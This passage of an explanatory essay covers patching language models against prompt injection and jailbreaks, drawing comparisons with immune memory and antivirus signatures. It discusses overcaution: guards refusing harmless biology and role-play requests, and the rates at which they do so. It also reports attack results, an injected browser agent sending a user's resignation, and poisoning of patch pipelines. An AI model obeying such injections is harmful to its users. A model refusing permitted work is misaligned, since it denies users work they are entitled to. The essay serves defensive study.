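|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% | 5% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% | 38% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% | 38% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% | 94% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The usual formula for effectiveness divides the drop by the starting rate, which gives 53%. But attackers can choose their method, and one who chose TAP and a calendar entry would have found the new model almost as easy to attack as the old one.

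The training didn't lengthen TAP's search, which reached its best result after 2,160 queries in each setting, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. One of the other two attackers had produced a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

The two models differ in more than this training, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the training's protection against attacks in ordinary language. They had already seen that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

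Shi and colleagues also combined the training with the warning that had helped produce it. In the calendar setting with the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection in that test came from the warning, which is only a few sentences in the prompt. They think the warning probably suits this simple setting too closely, and it could also get in the way when a user really wants to send private information to someone.

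### Attacking the model first

A developer can also try to find new attacks before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" for the agent in its web browser. A language model trained by reinforcement learning writes injections and tests them in a simulator, which returns what the agent would do and its reasoning. The attacking model then revises the injection before trying it for real. In one demonstration, an injection caused the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

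In December 2025, OpenAI retrained the agent on a new class of attack found this way and released the updated agent to all users. It gave no attack success rates from before or after the retraining. OpenAI's own attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. Using such an attacker partly solves the problem of noticing attacks, because the first successful attack happens in a simulation.

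By the following summer, OpenAI had trained a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, by having it play against a group of defending models that learned at the same time (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found working injections in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered had succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections still worked.

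At a 0.05% success rate, an attacker would need nearly 1,400 independent attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once. But The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 86% chance of getting through at least once.

GPT-Red is adaptive in one sense, since it revises an attack after seeing how the model responds. However, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections, so the model may have learned patterns specific to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI gives no success rate for a version of GPT-Red retrained against the finished GPT-5.6. Shi and colleagues' results for Gemini show how much a new search for attacks can change the measured success rate. But OpenAI can repeat the process for each model, and it says attack success rates have fallen with every release.

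These results concern prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The most prominent recent patch against a jailbreak came from Anthropic, which launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A jailbreak technique then led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that by 1 July a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The response was fast, but the figure covers a technique Anthropic already knew about, and we can infer little from it about what the same people would try next.

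Outsiders also can't easily count the jailbreaks that succeed between patches, because developers and attackers disagree about what counts as one. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, while Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

### Who pays in false refusals

Anthropic's rapid-response guard cut successful attacks twentyfold, but it also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false refusals rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Ten more patches that each added as much would push the rate above 50% if nothing offset the increase. Anthropic thinks it can reverse the increase by training on more harmless biology examples. Sangfor's results support this: its guard blocked far fewer harmless role-play requests after training on examples of them.

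False refusals can look negligible in ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype of its guards refused too many requests, but that an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a later system from the same line of work. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on that system, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The two percentages measure slightly different things, an increase in refusals and a refusal rate, but they suggest that a better design can reduce false refusals without reducing robustness.

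However, some users may be refused often even when the overall refusal rate is low. If one message in a thousand is an advanced biology question and the guard wrongly blocks 21.5% of those, the overall rate rises by only about 0.02 percentage points, but a biologist would have about one in five of these questions refused.

Anthropic has deliberately accepted that its classifiers will block some safe requests. It sets them to block anything that isn't clearly safe, and it made this "safety margin", as it calls it, wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, Anthropic expected many false positives in the near term but went ahead because misuse could be catastrophic. A blocked question goes to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets some kind of answer. This makes each mistake less serious, though a researcher who pays for the better model may disagree.

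A developer can also keep false refusals from rising by adjusting the guard's threshold after each patch, as Peng and colleagues did. But the adjustment can let more attacks through, which is probably why Tehabsim and colleagues' patched detectors caught fewer attacks from other families. A fixed false-refusal rate is therefore reassuring only if the developer also retests the guard on attacks that earlier patches stopped.

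Changing the main model's weights risks making it refuse harmless requests or perform worse on ordinary tasks. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion patched a model against one rewording, false refusals rose from 3% to 22% or more in the versions that worked best. The large developers report better results. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on general tasks and on requests designed to reveal excessive refusals. It says normal abilities were unaffected, but it published no false-refusal rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard where users compare answers.

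A leaderboard like that would probably miss the mistakes this training could cause. A person might ask an agent to open a document and follow the instructions in it, which few people would do in an ordinary chat. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in documents could ignore them.

### Forgetting, and the order of patches

A new patch can weaken an old one. *Rapid Poison* cites earlier work in which even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training. Developers who patch every few weeks take that risk each time.

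Anthropic tested two later versions of its guards on a saved set of attacks that outsiders had used successfully against an early version, and the results are mildly reassuring. The research version blocked 93.1% of the attacks, and the version Anthropic was preparing to release in 2025 blocked 98.3%. The trend is similar across OpenAI's releases, where the class of attack that once worked 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 has not come close to that rate again.

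Neither result rules out forgetting. The developers may have trained each new version on the old attacks again, which would restore any protection that had faded. Yu and colleagues did expose a model to an attack it had learned earlier, but the attack in between could by itself have protected the model.

Retraining on old attacks is also practical for a guard classifier. If training takes under an hour, the developer can start from the same original guard each time and train it on every attack collected so far, in mixed order. The guard is then never patched in sequence, so it has no earlier patches to forget. This becomes harder as the collection grows, and it takes much more compute for a large main model. A small guard may also still be unable to learn all the attacks well, because they compete for its limited capacity.

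If the developer adds patches one after another, their order could matter. The first influenza strains a person is infected with have a lasting influence on the immune response to later ones. Similarly, a guard that first learned to detect role-play by its wording might keep relying on wording for new kinds of role-play, even if other examples would have taught it a more general way to detect them.

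To test whether the order of training has a lasting effect, researchers could train one copy of a guard on attack A and then attack B, a second copy on B and then A, and a third on both together. They would then test all three on A, B and an unfamiliar attack. If the first two copies differed on the unfamiliar attack by more than repeated runs of the same training do, the order would have had a lasting effect.

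The developers' figures aren't enough to answer this question, because each comes from a single order of training. The smaller studies give conflicting hints. After learning FigStep, Yu and colleagues' model let through slightly more MM-SafetyBench attacks than models with no earlier training. Either imprinting or chance could have caused this. At Sangfor, five rounds of training on other threats improved the guard's handling of mathematical notation before it had trained on any. The early patches seem to have helped, although a different order might have helped more.

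### Checking what the pipeline learns from

Attackers can feed poisoned examples to a pipeline that learns from attacks, training its guard to block harmless messages or allow harmful ones. *Rapid Poison* also reports tests of two safeguards.

In the first, a language model inspected each reported jailbreak before proliferation. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean examples, or about 11, and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones, including 24.1% of the hardest type. Losing 11 good examples hardly matters, since Peng and colleagues' guard needed only one example per family. The missed poisoned examples matter more, because proliferation turns each one into several training examples.

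The second safeguard replaced the model that generates the variants with one trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This cut the share of harmless professional law questions that a poisoned guard blocked from 98% to zero. However, the researchers tested only one subject and used attacks they had fixed in advance. They expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better, as such attackers have against other defences.

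*Rapid Poison* (2026) concludes that rapid response can't be fast, general and safe from tampering at once. That seems too strong, because the second safeguard, changing the generator, needn't slow the pipeline down. However, a more resistant model might write less useful variants.

A developer can also test each new guard on harmless messages and break down the results by subject and format. A poisoned guard may behave normally on almost all messages, so the damage might not show in the overall false-refusal rate. The breakdown would also reveal accidental errors, such as a patch that blocks a fifth of biology questions. If the results look wrong, the developer can keep the old guard running while staff read the reported jailbreaks that the new one is based on. These checks might add a few hours to a patch that already takes days to reach production.

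## Where the comparison with immunity holds and where it fails

Testing a new guard on harmless messages before release resembles a check the body runs on young T cells. These cells carry random receptors, some of which bind the body's own proteins. Most cells with such receptors die in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, before they can attack anything. In the 1990s computer scientists copied this check, and later other parts of immunity, to protect computers from viruses and break-ins. Their results help in judging how closely patches resemble immune memory. The comparison is useful if it leads to testable predictions about patches.

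### Telling self from non-self

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a program that detects changes to a file. Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The program cuts the file into short strings of bits, generates random strings, discards any that match a piece of the file, and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches part of the file, the file must have changed, perhaps because of a virus. The program needs no example of the virus beforehand.

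Two strings match if they agree at enough neighbouring positions, for example eight in a row out of 32. The chance that every detector misses a random change is then:

miss rate = (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that two random strings match and N is the number of detectors. With p at about 5% and 46 detectors, the formula gives 9%, and the measured rates ran from 8.5% to 15.7%. The formula leaves out the size of the file, which strongly affects how many random strings the program has to generate. To get 46 usable detectors for a file of only 512 bytes, it had to generate about 35,000.

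With one setting, ten detectors caught a simple virus called Timid in all 100 trials. Small changes were harder to detect, and 50 detectors caught a change to a single instruction only 38% of the time. The program can't detect deletions. Forrest and colleagues add that a virus made from rearranged pieces of the original file could get past it.

In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* (2000), Hofmeyr and Forrest applied the idea to a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. Each string stood for a connection between two computers, and each computer had 100 detectors. In simulations built from recorded traffic, the system caught all seven intrusions, most of which were probes for weak points, and raised fewer than two false alarms a day.

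Hofmeyr and Forrest also gave their system a memory. When several detectors responded to the same unfamiliar string and an operator confirmed the threat, the detector that matched most closely became a memory detector. It lasted indefinitely and needed one match to raise the alarm instead of ten. When Hofmeyr and Forrest first sent 1,000 unfamiliar connections, the system detected 25% of them. When they sent the same connections twenty days later, it detected 75%. This looks like a secondary response, though the lower threshold probably accounts for part of the increase. The test didn't include variants of those connections, so it doesn't show whether the memory would have worked on them too.

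The system had to ignore ordinary traffic to web servers, because a web server gets connections from new computers all day and has no stable normal pattern. Chatbots have the same problem, so a guard that blocked every unfamiliar message would block a large share of users. AdaptiveGuard comes closest to this part of immunity because it flags unfamiliar inputs, and it runs the same risk.

Telling self from non-self is probably the part of immunity that fits chatbots worst. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994), Kephart argued that rejecting harmless things it doesn't recognise rarely hurts the body, except in blood transfusions and transplants. But people install new software all the time, and a false alarm can lead them to delete a program they need.

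### Signatures, and viruses that rewrite themselves

Kephart, who worked at IBM, was more interested in memory. Antivirus software of the time searched files for signatures, sequences of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that occurred in every copy of a virus and hardly anywhere else. Experts chose signatures by hand, which could take days, while two or three new viruses appeared every day.

Kephart's system ran a suspected virus alongside decoy programs, waited for it to infect them and looked for bytes that were the same in every infected decoy. It left out data such as text messages, because a virus writer could change those without breaking the virus. From the remaining candidates, it picked the sequence least likely to occur in ordinary software, based on a half-gigabyte collection of such software. The scanner could also accept a few mismatched bytes to recognise variants. By 1994 the system had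 produced signatures for about 1,500 viruses, and IBM needed only one half-time expert, compared with a dozen or more at some competitors. Sangfor's pipeline does much the same for jailbreaks, including the check against harmless material.

*Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how virus writers soon made signatures less useful. Some encrypted the body of the virus with a different key in each infection, so only a short decryption routine stayed the same. Scanners searched for that routine instead. Writers then built polymorphic viruses, which also generate a new decryption routine for each infection, leaving no fixed sequence of bytes to search for.

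Antivirus companies built scanners that ran a suspect program in a simulated computer, where it could do no damage, until the virus had decrypted itself. The scanner then searched the simulated memory for the virus's unchanging body. With this method, researchers could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. A virus could still escape by padding its decryption routine with so many useless instructions that the scanner stopped the simulation before the virus was decrypted. A scanner that spent five minutes on every file would have caught almost all of these viruses, but it would have been too slow for anyone to use.

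Schultz, Eskin and colleagues, in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables*, measured how narrow signatures can be. They wrote their own signature scanner because commercial ones already recognised every malicious program in their collection of 3,265. Their scanner caught all the programs it had signatures for and 34% of the others, with no false alarms. A classifier that learned from the programs' machine code caught 98% of new ones but flagged 6% of harmless programs. When they set its threshold so that false alarms fell to 0.4%, it caught 66%. The new programs were a random fifth of the same collection, so many were probably relatives of those in the training data, and nobody had written them to beat the classifier.

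Deliberately altering a known virus can hide it from commercial scanners. *Static Analysis of Binaries for Malicious Code Detection* (Christodorescu and Jha, 2003) lists altered versions of four known viruses that commercial tools failed to detect. *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, which describes the same line of work, reports that very simple transformations got past three commercial scanners. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, attributes the problem to scanners that match the form of the instructions and ignore what they do.

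The comparison with antibodies predicts this weakness, which Peng and colleagues' regular expressions shared. Fixing it with looser signatures is difficult. Griffin, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* that one string can match many variants of a malware family, but that it is hard to generate such strings automatically with few enough false alarms.

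### Recall from a similar input

Immune memory does better than a list of signatures because it doesn't need an exact match. Smith, Forrest and Perelson argue in *Immunological Memory is Associative* that it belongs with associative memories, a known class of computer memories that recall a stored response even when the input is only similar to the original.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a person has 10 million to 100 million different B-cell receptors at any time, and that between 10¹² and 10¹⁶ different antigens are possible. That makes at least 10,000 antigens for every receptor, so each receptor has to bind near matches. They picture receptors and antigens as points in a space where a shorter distance means tighter binding. An antigen activates every cell within a certain distance, a region called its ball of stimulation. After the infection, memory cells remain in that region.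 If a related antigen arrives later and its ball overlaps the first one, the memory cells in the overlap respond, and the strength of the response is roughly proportional to their number.

Sparse distributed memory, designed by the computer scientist Pentti Kanerva, works in nearly the same way. Its addresses may be 1,000 bits long, which allows far more addresses than any computer could store, so the memory has only about a million locations scattered among them. It stores an item by writing a copy to every location whose address differs from the item's address by less than a set number of bits. It reads by adding up the contents of all the locations near the requested address. A slightly wrong address still reaches many of the same locations and returns much the same result.

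Leng and colleagues' guard works much like immune memory, comparing a new input with its nearest stored neighbours. The main difference is in how the two handle inputs unlike anything stored. An immune response fades as the overlap shrinks, whereas the guard still chooses one of its two labels. The comparison suggests a simple improvement, which is to let the guard's confidence fall with distance and send doubtful inputs to a slower check.

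Fine-tuned weights are less similar to immune memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes a memory that works as a neural network, with two sets of weights and a very large number of units between them. One set determines which locations respond to an address, and the other holds what those locations store. Writing to the memory changes only the stored contents, so the distance between any two addresses stays the same. Fine-tuning a language model can change how it represents its inputs, and so which inputs it treats as similar. A patch made this way may affect inputs that are not close to the attack, or may work only when a particular phrase is present.

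In the simplest version of Smith and colleagues' model, where all the balls are the same size, training on either of two attacks should protect equally well against the other, because distance is the same in both directions. Distance alone therefore can't explain Yu and colleagues' result, in which training on MM-SafetyBench protected fully against FigStep but training on FigStep did little against MM-SafetyBench.

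Smith and colleagues point out that any associative memory has trouble when two similar inputs need different responses. Researchers have suggested that this happens in some malaria infections, where earlier exposure to a harmless relative of the antigen may misdirect the immune response. A guard faces the same problem when a harmless role-play request looks like a role-play jailbreak. False refusals should therefore cluster around requests that resemble known attacks, as they did in tests by Sangfor and by Hu and Hooi.

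Autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, is a version of this problem. In the opinion of Janeway and colleagues, there would be no autoimmune disease without immune memory. If they are right, some false refusals may be unavoidable in an AI system with a memory of past attacks, and a developer can reduce them but shouldn't expect to eliminate them.

The other prediction is that a guard may fail to learn from attacks it already blocks. Smith and colleagues describe how memory cells from an old infection can clear a vaccine before the body learns anything specific to it. The body then has no useful memory against a later strain that resembles the vaccine but not the old infection. The same could happen to a defence that learns only from successful attacks, as Hu and Hooi's does. Suppose its rule against attack A also stops a similar attack, B. The system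 then writes no rule for B, so attack C, which resembles B but not A, gets through. A developer could test this by training one guard on successful attacks only and another on blocked ones as well. Piet and colleagues' detector already trains on everything it flags.

### Attackers who plan

Viruses mutate at random, and selection keeps the few mutations that help. A person who writes jailbreaks can instead read a refusal, guess what caused it and change that part of the prompt. If role-play stops working, they can switch to computer code the same afternoon. Influenza has to reach a new form through a series of viruses that can each infect people.

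Polymorphic computer viruses changed only their appearance, using engines that people had carefully designed, rather than mutating at random. Nachenberg notes that random mutations usually leave a biological virus unable to survive, but that biological viruses persist because there are so many copies. A computer virus that mutated randomly would mostly crash the programs it infected and reveal its presence.

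A developer who uses antigenic drift as a guide will test patches on slight variations of known jailbreaks and overestimate how well the patches work. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted old prompt injections much better than new ones found by automated attackers.

Defenders can plan too, which the immune system can't. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on a mutation engine that an antivirus researcher could then handle in hours. Proliferation gives developers a similar advantage, which is greatest when the developer's model generates changes similar to the attacker's.

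Mutations can also harm a virus. The haemagglutinin on an influenza virus must still attach to cells, so some changes that would hide it from antibodies would also disable it. Rewording a request, by contrast, usually doesn't make the answer less useful. Putting a request in the past tense, for instance, hardly changes what the person gets if the model answers.

Some disguises weaken the attack, because the model misreads the request or gives a less detailed answer. The attacker also always needs an answer they can use. Polymorphic viruses had a similar limit, because they had to decrypt themselves before they could run. By this reasoning, a guard that checks answers should keep working across more disguises than one that checks requests. However, Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording alone could change a guard's verdict on many harmful answers, so the answer can vary too. A fair test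 would train one guard on requests and another on answers from the same attacks, then try both on new disguises.

### Many copies of one model

People have different immune histories, so a strain that gets past one person's antibodies may fail against a neighbour's. But all copies of a hosted model have the same weights and usually the same guard, so once someone posts a working jailbreak online, everyone who reads it can use it.

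Forrest and colleagues saw this danger in antivirus software and proposed giving each computer its own random detectors. A set of 100 detectors missed a change to a single instruction 24% of the time. If five computers had independent sets, the chance that all five missed it would be 0.24⁵, or about 0.08%.

That calculation suits a virus that has to spread, but an attacker who wants a single harmful answer needs only one copy of the model to fail. If five copies had different guards, each with a 24% miss rate, and the attacker could try them all, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.76⁵, or 75%. Giving users different guards would make a posted jailbreak less useful to its readers, but it could help an attacker who has several accounts.

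The developer could instead send every message through all five guards, which brings the chance of a miss back to 0.08% if their errors are independent. The errors probably won't be independent, since guards trained on similar data tend to miss similar attacks. Using all five would also block more harmless messages, nearly 5% if each guard wrongly blocks a different 1%. Another option is to replace the guards regularly, as Hofmeyr and Forrest's system did with its detectors. Each detector lasted two weeks on average before a new random one replaced it, so an intruder who found a gap couldn't rely on it for long.

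One large advantage of identical copies is that a single patch can protect them all at once. A vaccine has to reach people one by one, and in the Canadian study only about 27% of those who tested negative for influenza had received one. Early antivirus companies had the same difficulty. Kephart complained that many customers used software more than a year out of date. He proposed that an infected computer send its neighbours a "kill signal" containing the virus's signature, which any infected neighbour would pass on. IBM had studied this only in theoretical models. A company that hosts its own model doesn't need such a scheme, because it can update one guard and cover every user. This doesn't work for open-weight models, since people who have downloaded an old version can keep using it.

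Mistakes spread as quickly as fixes. Kephart worried that false alarms, software bugs or malicious users could send faulty kill signals across a network. A bad patch to a hosted guard would affect every user at once. The developer can limit the damage by releasing each patch to a small share of users first, but this leaves the others exposed to the jailbreak a little longer.

Vaccination can also eradicate a threat, which patching can't do. Janeway and colleagues describe how vaccination eradicated smallpox by the late 1970s, after which countries could stop vaccinating. A blocked jailbreak still exists online and may work again if a later version of the guard has lost its protection, so the developer has to keep testing for it.

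### No agreed distance between texts

Influenza researchers can measure how far a strain has diverged by counting changed amino acids or comparing titres. For texts, there are several possible measures of difference but no agreed one. Counting changed characters makes a request in Base64 look completely different from the original, though the meaning is the same. It also makes a question about making a bomb look very similar to one about making bread. Distances between embeddings come closer to measuring differences in meaning, but they may not reflect how a request is disguised. Distances between hidden states vary with the model used to compute them.

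The setting of an attack can also matter. PIGuard missed about half of the attacks it had trained on when the exact same words appeared in a new place, even though their distance from the training examples was zero by any measure based on wording alone.

Without an agreed measure, nobody can say how far Peng and colleagues' altered attacks were from the originals, or whether another team's variants were closer. Peng and colleagues' 93.6% is therefore hard to apply to any other attack. Researchers could look for a better measure as Li and Deem did for influenza. They would take many variants of several attack families, calculate each variant's distance from the training examples in different ways, and see which distance best predicts how often a patched guard misses the variants. The decisive test would use an attack family that was not used to choose the measure.

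A developer may not need such a measure as badly as a vaccine maker does. Scientists use ferrets and amino acid counts partly because they can't infect people with each new strain, and the ferrets were a poor guide to subclade K. A developer can test a new attack directly against a patched guard in seconds, but only once somebody has written the attack. The developer still has to guess which variants to prepare for.

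### Vaccines against falsehoods

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) use the language of vaccination for a different problem, stopping models from repeating misinformation. They fine-tune a model on false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. They mix these examples with much more true material. The idea comes partly from inoculation theory in psychology, which holds that people resist a misleading argument better after meeting a weakened form of it.

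The paper distinguishes its method from adversarial training. A model can endorse a false claim in clear, ordinary prose, so training it to resist disguised inputs wouldn't necessarily help.

Raza and colleagues used 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, which made up 5% of the training mix. Across four models, the average rejection rate for new false claims rose from 46% to 76%. In another test, a model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political claims. Before any training, the four models had rejected 42% to 51% of a mixed set, so some of the protection probably carried over to other subjects.

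For Mistral 7B, raising the dose from 5% to 20% false claims increased rejections from 79% to 85% but lowered the model's MMLU score from 57.9% to 55.2%. Developers who patch against jailbreaks face a similar trade-off when they choose how many refusals to include. The rejection rates are a poor guide to how well a patch would work, because nobody rewrote the false claims after a model rejected them, as an attacker might do with a failed jailbreak.
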